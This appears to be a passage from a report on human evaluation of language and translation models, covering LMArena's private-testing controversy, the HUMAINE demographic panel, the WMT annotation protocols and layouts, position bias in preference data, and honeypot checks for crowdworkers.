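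| The site had silently retired 205 of 243 public models | It would mark retired models clearly | A public list records models retired from voting |

A rough calculation supports LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck. If 50 equally good variants each received 3,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the luckiest would score about 14 points too high on average. With 27 variants and 1,000 votes each, the error would be about 22 points. A 22-point lead corresponds to winning 53% of votes, which is small but could move a model up several places where scores are close. New votes after release correct this error, so the preliminary label is a sensible safeguard.

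A second advantage of many private tests is that a developer can learn what Arena's voters like and release the variant that suits them best. New votes don't remove this advantage. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site. LMArena objected that a model judge scores Arena-Hard, so the result doesn't show what would happen with human voters. It also argued that helping developers find their best model is a proper use of a benchmark. That argument is sound only if Arena's voters want the same things as the people who will use the model.

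The researchers also asked the site to publish every private result and to limit how many variants each developer can test at a time, for example to three. Arena's current policy includes neither measure. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the operators' first response, on social media, avoided the question of unpublished scores. Without those scores, readers can't tell whether a high rating came from one attempt or from the best of 27.

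Arena makes money by selling evaluations, and its customers include the companies it ranks. In June 2026, it reported annualized sales of $100 million. When it became a company, it promised to remain neutral, but outsiders need the votes to check its calculations. In May 2025, it promised to publish all the votes behind its public leaderboard. Under its current policy, it commits to releasing only part of its data.

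### Recruiting a panel for HUMAINE

Arena's public vote records include the language of each prompt but no information about the voter's age or background. Panel studies collect those details. An early example is PRISM, a 2024 dataset by Kirk and colleagues that linked the backgrounds and views of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their conversations with 21 language models. Researchers could see whose preferences they were measuring, but the sample was spread too thinly to rank models reliably within most groups.

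HUMAINE covered two countries with many more people. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 participants in the US and the UK to compare 28 models. They set out to fill 22 groups evenly:

| Characteristic | US groups | UK groups |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over | 18–34, 35–54, 55 and over |
| Ethnicity | White, African American, Hispanic, Asian | White, Black, Asian, other |
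| Politics | Democrat, Republican, Independent | Conservative, Labour, Liberal Democrat, Green, Reform UK |

One person could belong to several groups and take part once for each. Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. They had to send at least three messages before they could judge, and the median conversation had six turns. Sending identical messages let participants compare the models on the same conversation, but a follow-up question may suit one answer and make little sense after the other.

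Participants then picked a winner or declared a tie on five questions. Four came from a pilot study of what drives people's preferences: how well the model performed the task and reasoned, its communication style, how smoothly it adapted to the conversation, and its trustworthiness, ethics and safety. The fifth was which model won overall.

During the chat, a small OpenAI model checked for signs of low effort, such as single-word messages, and warned participants who showed them. The researchers removed participants who received three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of the sample. This check could miss someone who had another chatbot write the messages, and it didn't test whether participants read the answers before voting.

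HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour and a session typically took 15 minutes, so each comparison cost about £2.25. The 119,890 judgments came from about 24,000 comparisons, so participants' pay totalled around £54,000. For that money, HUMAINE got far fewer comparisons than Arena gets from unpaid volunteers, but it also got longer conversations and information about who was judging. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes a later version of the dataset with 174,000 votes on 33 models.

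### Weighting the panel

A panel with equal numbers in every group doesn't look like the population, so the researchers adjusted the results to match US and UK census data. They used an extended Bradley–Terry model that allows for ties and lets a model's strength vary between people:

strength for one person = θ + (u_age + u_ethnicity + u_politics) / √3

θ is the model's overall strength, and each u is an adjustment for one of the person's groups. If older people tend to like a model less, its u for that age group is negative. The method keeps these adjustments close to zero unless the votes give good evidence for a difference. To get a rating for the whole population, the researchers averaged the adjustments according to each group's share of the census.

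A model might have an age adjustment of +0.3 for the youngest group, 0 for the middle one and −0.3 for the oldest. If these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population, the weighted average is −0.03. On a volunteer site where 80% of voters were in the youngest group and 10% in each of the others, the average would be +0.21, so the model would look better than it does to the whole population.

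Weighting corrects only for the characteristics that the researchers measured, which didn't include education or gender, for example. A 60-year-old who takes paid online studies may be more comfortable with computers than most people that age, and giving that person's vote more weight doesn't correct for this.

### How much the groups differed

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Below the leaders, many models were too close to separate.

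Rankings varied most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group was 2.8 places from its overall rank, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans under 35 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the older groups in both countries.

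Some of these shifts must be due to chance, since closely matched models can swap places after a few votes. But the groups were of broadly similar size, so chance should have affected ethnicity and politics about as much as age, and the larger shift for age is probably real. That shift doesn't show why older and younger people disagreed. Participants chose their own topics, so a model could do worse with older people because they asked about different things.

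The questions also differed in how well they separated the models. Participants declared a tie in only 10% of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65% when judging trust, ethics and safety. Neither model is likely to do anything unsafe in an ordinary chat about cooking or sport, so participants have nothing to compare, and the high tie rate is no evidence that the models are equally safe. Petrova and colleagues recommend testing such qualities with specially designed conversations.

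All three authors work at Prolific, which sells researchers access to its participants and so benefits commercially from a finding that rankings depend on who takes part. Prolific has published the data and software, so others can check the analysis.

### Whose preferences count

Arena measures the preferences of people who choose to visit a site for comparing chatbots, on the questions they bring to it. They may have a real problem to solve, and so a reason to care about the answer. HUMAINE comes closer to measuring the preferences of adults in two countries, but its participants had to come up with topics for a study, so their questions may not be representative even if the panel is. A model judge classified 71.5% of their conversations as looking for information and only 2.4% as technical help.

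The right choice depends on who will use the result. A developer making a general chatbot for enthusiasts could learn a lot from Arena's votes, which are numerous enough to show small differences between models. The company in the tenancy example would do better to recruit renters of different ages and incomes and ask them to bring questions from their own tenancies. It would still need a lawyer to check whether the answers the renters preferred stated the deposit rule correctly.

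## Interface design in the WMT translation evaluations

WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, has had people judge competing translation systems since 2006. All the systems translate the same documents, and evaluators score the translations one segment (a sentence or short paragraph) at a time. The organisers have changed the interface and the rating scale several times, and some of them ran experiments comparing the two latest designs with earlier ones.

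The earliest WMT evaluators gave separate scores for how well a translation kept the meaning and how fluently it read. In 2008, WMT switched to ranking competing translations, which took less effort and produced better agreement. In 2017, it replaced ranking with Direct Assessment (DA), in which evaluators score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. In 2022, it added more descriptive labels along the scale. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) recount this history in *Error Span Annotation*.

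### One sentence under three protocols

In one item from the data, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" into German as "ich habe die Burrata-Dimension eingegeben", which sounds as if the speaker had typed the dimension into a computer. The correct verb, "eingetreten", also needs "bin" in place of "habe".

An evaluator using direct assessment (DA) reads the source and the translation and gives the translation a score, such as 70. A stricter evaluator might give it 40, and neither score would show which word was wrong.

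Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) has a trained specialist mark each error instead. The specialist highlights "eingegeben", chooses a type from a long list (here, mistranslation) and decides whether the error is major or minor. A formula converts the marks into a score:

score = −5 × major errors − 1 × minor errors

One major mistranslation therefore scores −5.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) drops the error types. The evaluator highlights each error, labels it major or minor, and then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. The evaluator who judged the burrata sentence highlighted "habe" and "eingegeben" separately, though both come from one wrong verb, and gave the sentence a score of 70.

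This sentence also shows why Kocmi and colleagues use the evaluator's own score instead of the formula. The formula would deduct from 1 to 10 points for the same mistake, depending on the severity the evaluator chooses and whether they mark one word or two. It also penalises long segments, because a text with twice as many errors loses twice as many points even if it is twice as long.

| | DA | MQM | ESA |
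|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator records | Score | Place, type and severity of errors | Place and severity of errors, then score |
| Evaluators needed | Translators or bilingual speakers | Trained specialists | Translators or bilingual speakers |
| Typical time per segment | No comparable figure | 49 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Hourly pay in the experiment | No comparable figure | Double | Standard |

MQM annotators earned double the pay rate of ESA annotators and took longer, so an MQM judgment cost nearly three times as much as an ESA judgment. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that MQM can cost up to ten times as much as DA.

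### How reliable the three protocols are

DA is cheap but noisy. When evaluators scored whole paragraphs, DA left many systems statistically tied that MQM could separate, so it needs many more judgments to reach the same conclusion. In 2023, DA ranked the human translation first in only two of eight language pairs. Kocmi and colleagues treat this as a fault in DA because they assume the human translation should be best, but that assumption has become less reliable as systems have improved.

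The study compared ESA with MQM on the output of 12 systems and one human translation from English into German. Eight bilingual speakers and ten translators used ESA in separate runs, and ten specialists used MQM. The study then checked each ranking against an earlier, more thorough MQM evaluation by WMT. ESA and the new MQM run each put 74 of the 78 pairs of systems in the same order as the earlier evaluation, while DA did clearly worse. Matching the new MQM run is a good result for ESA because the earlier evaluation also used MQM.

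Two months later, the same evaluators judged the same documents again. This measures self-agreement.

| Correlation between scores | ESA | MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Same evaluator, two months apart (Pearson) | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Same evaluator, two months apart (Kendall) | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Different evaluators (Pearson) | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Different evaluators (Kendall) | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Kendall's depends only on their order. ESA did better in three of the four comparisons, though Kocmi and colleagues describe it as better in all four. The comparison between different evaluators is also somewhat unfair to MQM, because the two MQM runs used different software and showed the translations in different orders.

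All these correlations are low, and individual error marks are even less repeatable. When MQM evaluators returned to a segment, their new marks overlapped their old ones only 29% of the time. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low overlap between different human evaluators' marks in WMT's 2023 data, with an F1 of at most 0.51. WMT's rankings are much steadier because each system's rank is based on the average of hundreds of scores.

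### The same protocol with different people

The number of errors marked differed more between groups of evaluators than between ESA and MQM. In Kocmi and colleagues' experiment, the bilingual speakers using ESA marked 0.45 errors per segment, and the translators using ESA marked 1.00. The new group of MQM specialists marked 0.53, compared with 3.37 in WMT's own MQM evaluation of the same translations.

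Popov, Negodin and colleagues found a similar gap when they repeated part of WMT's 2024 English-to-Russian evaluation (*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, 2026). Their in-house evaluators used ESA and marked 3.34 errors per segment, five times as many as WMT's evaluators marked in the same texts. They took about two and a half minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds for WMT's evaluators. The new scores sorted eight translations into six statistically distinct groups, compared with only two for WMT's scores on the same sample.

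Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluators may matter even more than the protocol. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may have come from differences in the interface and instructions. The in-house group's guidelines had extra examples of major and minor errors, and its evaluators saw all eight translations of a segment together.

The same researchers also had 13 professional translators use RATE, a protocol the researchers had designed. It has fewer error types than MQM, five levels of severity instead of two, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency. The translators marked 4.66 errors per segment and spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each. The human translation and the best system received the same combined score (83.9), but the separate scores suggested that the best systems were more accurate than the human translator and less fluent. DA and ESA can't show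 this difference because they use a single score, and each evaluator decides how much style should count towards it.

Collecting the extra detail takes much longer. At the median times, evaluating the 3,976 translated segments in the sample would take about 420 hours with RATE and 38 hours at the speed of WMT's evaluators.

### Clearer anchors and a tutorial

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026) reports two experiments with professional translators working from English into Japanese. The method rewrites ESA's instructions and scale, and it can show several translations of the same document side by side. The researchers tested these two changes separately.

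The older ESA scale had brief descriptions, called anchors, at four points: nonsense at 0, substantial problems at 33, small problems at 66 and perfect at 100. Evaluators could also choose any number in between. The new scale moves in steps of five and has a fuller anchor for each of five ranges.

| Score | Meaning and style | Work still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100 | Complete meaning, perfectly natural | Little or no proofreading |
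| 65–80 | Nearly complete meaning, slightly awkward | Light proofreading |
| 45–60 | Main ideas, with noticeable mistakes or omissions | Substantial revision |
| 25–40 | Partial and confusing | A major rewrite |
| 0–20 | Wrong or incoherent | A new translation |

The last column is probably the most useful part, because translators regularly judge how much work a text needs. The tenancy evaluation could use the same idea, with ranges from "a lawyer would send this unchanged" to "a lawyer would start again".

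Evaluators also went through a six-step interactive tutorial. It used translations into English, although the actual task was to evaluate translations into Japanese. Using English let the researchers be sure that the tutorial's errors were real and know how serious they were. It also let them reuse the tutorial for other target languages.

The test of these changes used four translations, one of them human, and one duplicate. Evaluators saw one translation at a time under both designs.

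| One translation per screen | Older ESA | New scale and tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two evaluators (points) | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| Difference between one evaluator's two scores (points) | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Errors marked per segment | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Seconds per segment | 151.0 | 167.3 |
| Stability of the ranking | 0.964 | 0.962 |

The first two rows show the average difference between two scores for the same translation. Stability measures how well rankings from random portions of the data match the ranking from all of it, where 1 is a perfect match.

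Evaluators agreed with each other more under the new design, by more than the margin of error. The coarser scale alone does not explain this, because rounding to the nearest five moves some pairs of scores closer together and others further apart, and these changes cancel out on average. Evaluators also marked a quarter more errors. They preferred the new scale, rating the fixed steps 3.8 out of 5 (against 3.3 for a continuous scale) and the detailed anchors 4.2 (against 3.5 for the older ones).

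Other measures did not improve. Evaluators took 11% longer per segment, the gain in self-agreement was well within the margin of error, and stability fell marginally, although Zouhar and colleagues write that it rose. Stability had little room to rise because the experiment used only four translations of clearly different quality. The anchors, steps, colours and tutorial all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

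### One to four translations per screen

The main experiment tested how many translations to show at once. It used 97 segments in 38 documents, drawn from news, videos and social media posts. Each document had nine machine translations, one human translation and two duplicates, which were shown one, two, three or four to a screen. An evaluator saw all twelve versions of a document in the same layout, but the layout could change for the next document. This let each person try several layouts without judging the same document in more than one. The researchers ran the experiment twice with different evaluators to measure how well people agreed.

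| Translations per screen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per segment | 77.8 | 55.4 | 53.7 | 59.3 |
| Seconds per marked error | 40.5 | 42.2 | 35.3 | 38.2 |
| Difference between two evaluators (points) | 20.0 | 19.0 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| Difference between one evaluator's two scores (points) | 9.7 | 14.1 | 10.5 | 8.4 |
| Stability of the ranking | 0.802 | 0.786 | 0.813 | 0.797 |
| Errors marked per segment | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
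| Average score of the ten translations | 72.9 | 79.7 | 76.9 | 76.8 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators three translations at once, which cut the time per segment by 31%. The average difference between evaluators also fell, from 20 points to 17. When asked how many translations they could handle at most, evaluators answered 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4.

Showing several translations on one screen saves time partly because the evaluator reads the source only once. Zouhar and colleagues also expected that spotting a mistake in one translation would help evaluators find it in the others. But evaluators marked fewer errors with three translations on screen than with one (1.5 per segment instead of 1.9). If the time per error had stayed the same, this drop alone would have produced about two-thirds of the saving. Evaluators may have stopped marking trivial faults once they could see worse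 ones nearby, or they may have missed real errors. Counting how many known errors they found in each layout would distinguish these explanations.

Self-agreement did not improve either. The difference between an evaluator's two scores for the same translation was slightly larger with three translations per screen than with one, and much larger with two. It was smallest with four, but that result may overstate self-agreement. If the software let a translation and its duplicate appear on the same screen by chance, this would happen about 27% of the time with four per screen, and an evaluator who noticed could repeat the score.

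The time saved also varied by type of text. With three translations instead of one, the time per segment fell from 81 to 43 seconds for news and from 100 to 71 for videos, but stayed at about 55 for social media posts. The time for posts was lowest with two translations.

Evaluators gave higher scores when they saw several translations per screen. The average rose by four points with three translations and by nearly seven with two. The gap between the best and worst systems shrank from 22 points to 19. When scores move closer together, differences between evaluators tend to shrink too, even if nobody is judging more accurately. This may explain part of the fall in those differences from 20 points to 17. Stability is a fairer comparison because it depends only on the order of the systems, and it rose only slightly, from 0.802 to 0.813. This means the share of pairs of systems in the same order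 as in the full data rose from about 90.1% to about 90.7%.

There is strong evidence that showing three translations per screen speeds up evaluation, but weaker evidence that it improves quality. A team that adopts this layout can expect a ranking at least as stable for less money. Its scores won't be comparable with those from an older layout, because the change in layout alone could raise a system's score by four points.

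The human translation also ranked higher when evaluators saw three or four translations per screen (third) than when they saw one (fifth). The systems it passed were close to it, so the change may be due to chance. Evaluators may also find it easier to appreciate a human translator's careful word choice next to several machine translations.

### Position and neighbours on the screen

Showing outputs side by side creates new ways for one output to affect another's score. Zouhar and colleagues looked for three such effects.

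A translation's position on the screen had hardly any effect on its score, and the distribution of scores was nearly the same for each position. The evaluators were professionals who had to mark errors in every translation before scoring it. This probably helped, because they could not glance at the first column and guess the rest.

The researchers also tested whether a translation scores lower when similar translations appear next to it, since an error in one might alert the evaluator to the same error in the next. Easy sentences get both similar translations and high scores, which would distort a plain correlation between similarity and score. The researchers therefore compared a system's scores when its neighbours were worded much like its own output with its scores when they were not. The effect ranged from +0.4 to −1.1 points, depending on the layout and the measure of similarity, and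 averaged −0.2, which is too small and inconsistent to matter.

Showing a translation beside better ones had a more consistent effect, lowering scores in all six comparisons by about half a point on average and 1.4 points at most. This is small compared with the 19-point gap between the best and worst systems, but the two best were only 0.6 points apart when three translations were shown per screen. Random grouping prevents most of the distortion, because no system is consistently shown beside the strongest ones. Some of the effect remains because the best system is never shown beside itself, so its neighbours are slightly weaker on average than those of other systems. This slightly widens the gaps between systems' scores without changing their order.

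With three translations per screen, scores for two translations on the same screen also differed less, by 12.9 points on average compared with 17.8 for two on different screens. Zouhar and colleagues see this as a sign of greater consistency, but a smaller gap is an improvement only if the translations are that close in quality. The gap could also come from anchoring bias (unrelated to the anchors on a scale), in which the first score an evaluator gives pulls the next ones towards it.

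### A position difference in NVIDIA's data

A larger position difference, 5.1 percentage points, appeared in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of chatbot answers that NVIDIA built to train reward models. NVIDIA's vendor, Scale AI, had three to five people judge most pairs of answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2-Preference* that "Response 2" won 41.6% of the comparisons and "Response 1" won 36.5%, with no clear winner in the rest.

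They suggest two possible causes. Stronger models may have written more of the answers in the second position, in which case the evaluators were right. Or the answer evaluators read last may have been fresher in their minds. Most of the difference (3.7 of the 5.1 points) comes from cases where one answer was only slightly better. A small bias could most easily tip the choice in these cases, but a small difference in quality would also show up there.

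Evaluators had also scored each answer separately for helpfulness before choosing, and Response 2 scored higher in 39.3% of pairs, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. These scores can't show whether Response 2 was better or benefited from its position, because the same people gave them while looking at the same two answers. NVIDIA could find out by having new evaluators judge a sample of the pairs with the sides swapped. The advantage came from quality if it stayed with the same answers, and from position if it moved to the other ones.

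The dataset also shows the effect of forbidding ties. NVIDIA wanted evaluators to look closely at small differences, so they had to say which answer was better and by how much, unless neither was good enough to judge. When two answers had the same helpfulness score on a five-point scale, the evaluators still shared a preference in 45.5% of cases, so the comparison captured distinctions that the scale had missed. But evaluators who must choose between two equal answers also guess. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.49 at first. NVIDIA then kept the three most similar judgments for each pair and discarded pairs on which people still disagreed, which by design raised agreement, in this case to 0.88.

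Zouhar and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a real position bias in NVIDIA's data. Their translators gave separate scores on a detailed scale, while NVIDIA's evaluators had to pick a winner, so even a slight leaning counted as a full vote. Arena's voters also pick winners, and in some chats they favoured the left-hand answer.

### Order and attention over a session

The order of screens can affect evaluators' judgments, as can the order of items within a screen. An evaluator who judges twelve translations of one document understands the source better by the last translation, having read it many times. They may also notice a kind of error for the first time partway through a session and wonder how many earlier examples they missed.

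Evaluators sped up as they worked, by 0.17 seconds per segment with ESA and 0.20 with MQM. At that rate, an ESA evaluator would finish the hundredth segment about 17 seconds faster than the first. Kocmi and colleagues interpret this as learning, but evaluators who tire and start skimming would also speed up. Repeating a few early items late in the session would help separate the two explanations, because evaluators who are skimming should find fewer errors the second time, while those who are learning should not.

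A demanding interface may lead evaluators to skim more. When one evaluator had marked a minor error in a segment, a second evaluator also marked an error there 68% of the time with ESA but only 44% with MQM. Kocmi and colleagues suspect that MQM evaluators skipped small errors to avoid the work of classifying them. This is only a guess, because the two MQM runs involved very different groups, but it would explain why a longer list of error types doesn't always lead evaluators to mark errors more completely. The evaluators' main complaint in the same study was that some documents were too long.

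### What the countermeasures can and cannot fix

Randomly choosing which side each answer appears on is the cheapest protection against position bias. If position accounted for all of NVIDIA's 5.1-point difference, a model that always appeared second would seem about 23 points better than an equally good model on Arena's rating scale. Randomization removes this advantage from the average, but individual judgments are still just as biased. That bias matters more for training a reward model, which learns from single pairs, than for ranking models. Showing each pair in both orders to different people reveals which judgments depend on position, but it doubles the cost.

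With three or more outputs, organisers can balance the order exactly. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put every output in every position once. But B comes straight after A in two of the three, so a terrible A would make B look good. Using all six possible orders fixes this. Twelve translations have far too many possible orders to use them all, so Zouhar and colleagues shuffled the translations. Balancing the order also spreads evaluators' fatigue evenly across the systems, which keeps the ranking fair, but tired evaluators still judge poorly and add noise.

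Even when the models' names are hidden, the style of the text gives clues about which model wrote it, as it did in GDPval. Translations give fewer of these clues than chatbot answers because the source text determines most of a translation's content.

If evaluators can return to earlier screens, they can correct scores they gave before learning to recognise an error. Many annotation tools don't allow this, but Zouhar and colleagues' interface did. The benefit is unproven because every layout in their experiment allowed it, leaving no comparison. Evaluators also have to remember where the earlier cases were and be willing to go back, which a piece rate discourages. An evaluator whose standards have drifted may also change accurate early scores to fit the new standards.

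Zouhar and colleagues did not test forced reading or short sessions, so the case for these is mostly inference. An interface can force reading by locking the score until the evaluator has scrolled to the end or a set time has passed. This guarantees time on the screen but not attention, and it annoys fast, careful readers. A better way is to require an action that depends on the text, such as OpenAI's rule that evaluators first write down what they take a summary to mean. Under ESA, evaluators must similarly mark errors before they score, but a flawless translation and one that nobody read both end up with no marks. Organisers can catch some evaluators who don't read by hiding deliberately damaged translations among the real ones.

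Short sessions limit fatigue, though an evaluator may arrive tired from several hours of similar work for someone else. Short sessions also lose some of the speed that people gain with practice. One compromise is to start each session with a few practice items that don't count, then stop well before attention begins to fall, as measured by repeated items. That point will differ between a one-line post and a long legal answer, so each team has to find it for its own material.

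### The 2026 campaign

In the 2025 campaign, professional evaluators used ESA for most language pairs and MQM for two (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). For 2026, WMT announced contrastive evaluation as one of the year's largest changes (WMT, 2026). The instructions for its automatic scoring contest specified three translations per screen, with the surrounding document visible, in Pearmut, a platform by Zouhar and Kocmi (WMT, 2026).

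The findings are now published in *Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale*, which the organisers presented at the October conference in Budapest, according to the programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a November paper on translation models, cites it from the proceedings. The human judgments have also been released, as Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) note in *In the Blind*. WMT planned the campaign for 23 language pairs, compared with one in the July experiment. But because the campaign shows three translations on every screen, it can't show how the same evaluators would have scored them one at a time.

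Kanojia and colleagues entered translations that software had selected from the output of seven models. For some languages, these scored up to 17 points below the best systems. The neighbour effects that Zouhar and colleagues measured are all far too small to explain such a gap, but one could change the order of two leading systems half a point apart.

The "dynamic" part of the new design could make that more likely. WMT planned to have people evaluate nearly every submitted system, using a sampling method that adapts during the campaign instead of dropping weak systems beforehand. If such a method groups strong systems together to distinguish between them more precisely, each will score slightly lower because it appears beside other strong systems, and a plain average will understate their lead over the rest. Organisers can avoid this by using the method to set how often each system appears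 but choosing at random which systems appear beside it.

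## Hidden test items and what they can detect

Researchers at the University of Melbourne hid damaged translations among real ones so that they could check Mechanical Turk workers' scores without an expert. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues compared two ways of testing workers against their own scores in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013). They describe the finished method in *Can Machine Translation Systems be Evaluated by the Crowd Alone?* (2017).

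### Damaged copies and exact repeats

Workers received batches of 100 translations and scored them one per screen on an unnumbered slider, which the software read as 0 to 100. Seventy came from the competing systems. The other thirty were checks: ten human translations, ten damaged copies of system outputs from the same batch, and ten exact repeats. At least 40 other translations separated each original from its damaged copy or repeat, so workers would have had trouble remembering their first score.

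In one task, workers judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of a human translation shown above it. For this task, the software damaged copies by deleting a run of words. It deleted one word from a three-word translation, four from a twelve-word translation, and a fifth of the words from any translation longer than 20 words. In the other task, workers judged only whether the text was fluent, and the software damaged copies by repeating two of the words elsewhere in the sentence.

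The test for each worker has three steps:

1. Calculate how far the score fell from each original to its damaged copy.
2. Calculate the difference between the two scores for each exact repeat. This measures how much the worker's scores vary when the text hasn't changed.
3. Use a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares two groups of numbers by their order, to check whether the drops are larger than the repeat differences. Keep the worker if p is below 0.05.

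With a single batch, the third step amounts to comparing each of the ten drops with each of the ten repeat differences. A worker passes if the drop is larger in at least 73 of the 100 comparisons. Someone who scores at random passes no more than about one time in twenty. A second test removed workers whose second scores for the repeats differed significantly from their first.

| Task | Workers | Passed damaged-copy test | Passed both tests |
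|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English, meaning | 319 | 94 | 94 |
| Spanish to English, fluency | 102 | 54 | 53 |
| English to Spanish, meaning | 45 | 21 | 21 |
| English to Spanish, fluency | 37 | 22 | 21 |

The damaged-copy test removed 225 of the 319 workers in the largest group. The repeat test removed only two more people across all four tasks. Graham and colleagues conclude that the English-speaking workers were less reliable than the Spanish-speaking ones. But in the meaning tasks, the English speakers completed an average of 1.7 batches each, compared with 6.2 for the Spanish speakers, which may explain part of the difference. A careful worker whose scores vary a lot is more likely to fail when there are fewer pairs to compare. The researchers acknowledged that people could fail in good faith, and didn't refuse payment on this test alone.

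With the remaining workers, the method found a significant difference in 69.7% of pairs of Spanish-to-English systems, compared with 19.7% in WMT's own 2012 evaluation with the same number of judgments. But WMT used rankings by different people, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the filter.

The method needs no answer key, and software can make new damaged copies on demand. It also suits evaluators with unusual standards, because even a harsh evaluator passes by scoring the damaged copy lower than the original. Its main limitation is that deleted words are easy to notice. In the meaning task, the damaged copy was always shorter than the original, so someone who only compared lengths could pass. Damage should therefore resemble the errors that matter. For example, in the tenancy evaluation, the company could change only the deadline for returning the deposit.

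### How many honeypots a test needs

Honeypot items have known answers, so a team can count how many an evaluator gets right. If an evaluator has the same chance p of being right on each of n items, the probability of getting at least m right is:

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for k from m to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. For items with two choices, the results are:

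| Chance of being right per item | 2 of 2 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 83 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 25% | 5.5% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 75% | 56% | 53% | 41% | 4% |
| 90% | 81% | 93.0% | 95.7% | 99% |

With ten items, 5.5% of guessers pass, and 7.0% of evaluators who are right 90% of the time fail. Twenty items reduce these errors to 0.6% and 4.3%. But an evaluator who is right 75% of the time still passes about half the time with ten items and 41% of the time with twenty. A short test can catch people who aren't trying, but separating adequate evaluators from good ones takes closer to a hundred items.

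Decisions based on one item are much less reliable. *Swift Linked Data Miner* (2017) had crowdworkers check logical statements that software had extracted from data. It describes putting one test question in each set and discarding the set if the worker gets that question wrong. With yes-or-no questions, this rule keeps half of a guesser's sets and discards a tenth of the sets from someone who is right 90% of the time.

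### Density and placement

The same study recommends making 10% to 20% of items test questions. At 10%, an evaluator has to judge 200 items to see 20 test questions. If each item is a pair of long legal answers that takes five minutes to judge, that takes nearly 17 hours. With a higher share of test questions, the team can assess each evaluator sooner, but it pays for more judgments it can't use. Correct answers for the test questions can also be expensive to get. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) points out that teams tend to use crowdsourcing where correct answers are hard to get.

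Attention checks are cheaper because they need no expert. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people on Prolific label German TikTok comments as hostile to immigrants or not. Some items included instructions on which answers to select. In *Style Amnesia*, Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) had MTurk workers judge the emotion or accent of recorded speech, and added a clip in which a voice states the correct answer, so that workers could not reliably pass the check without listening.

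Honeypots can also cover open-ended work. Qure.ai, a medical AI company, hired three people to transcribe and translate calls to a health hotline in Mozambique and extract facts from them. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes how the company hides calls that doctors and other trusted staff have already processed among the others, and scores each part of the work differently. For transcripts, the score depends on how many characters need correcting. For translations, a model estimates whether the meaning matches, because two good translations may share few words.

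| Project | Hidden items | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hakimi and colleagues | About 10 attention checks per 100 items in the qualification round, then 5, then 3 | 80% |
| Lin and colleagues | 1 attention check with every 4 real clips | Pass, or a new person redoes the task |
| Khan | 3 honeypots in every 30 calls | 85% for transcripts, 90% for translations and facts |
| Joko | Items with expert-verified answers | 30% agreement with experts |

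These standards are hard to compare because the tasks differ. Joko's 30% minimum is probably low. The seven rating scales had between two and five points, so random answers would match the experts' exactly about a third of the time. If agreement meant exact matches, the minimum would remove only people who did worse than a typical guesser. Khan calls the Qure.ai thresholds educated guesses. Managers can change them, but each score keeps the threshold that applied at the time, so changing a threshold doesn't make earlier work fail.

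Hakimi and colleagues made their checks most frequent in the qualification round, where failing them removes unsuitable people before the main work. One of eight candidates failed after getting two of three checks right. Failing people for one miss in three checks is harsh, because someone who slips on 5% of attention checks would fail 14% of the time.

Checks at the start alone can't show whether people stay careful. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* found that testing both at the start and at regular intervals kept quality significantly higher than either alone. Adding warnings and bonuses helped further. The workers labelled images and received feedback on the test items, so hidden items in text evaluation may have a smaller effect.

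### Leaks and shortcuts

Honeypots stop working once evaluators can recognise them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that workers can identify them collectively and then answer only those items carefully. Repetition can reveal a honeypot, since most real items appear only once. If the software picks each honeypot at random from a pool of 50, an evaluator who has been shown 12 honeypots has a 76% chance of having seen at least one more than once. Software can prevent repeats by recording who has seen which item, but workers can still identify honeypots by telling each other which items they saw.

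A team therefore needs a supply of new honeypots. At Qure.ai, any call that trusted staff have fully processed can become one, so the pool grows as they work. Other teams could retire items after a fixed number of uses. If the share of people who get an old item right rises suddenly, without a similar rise on new items, that would suggest a leak.

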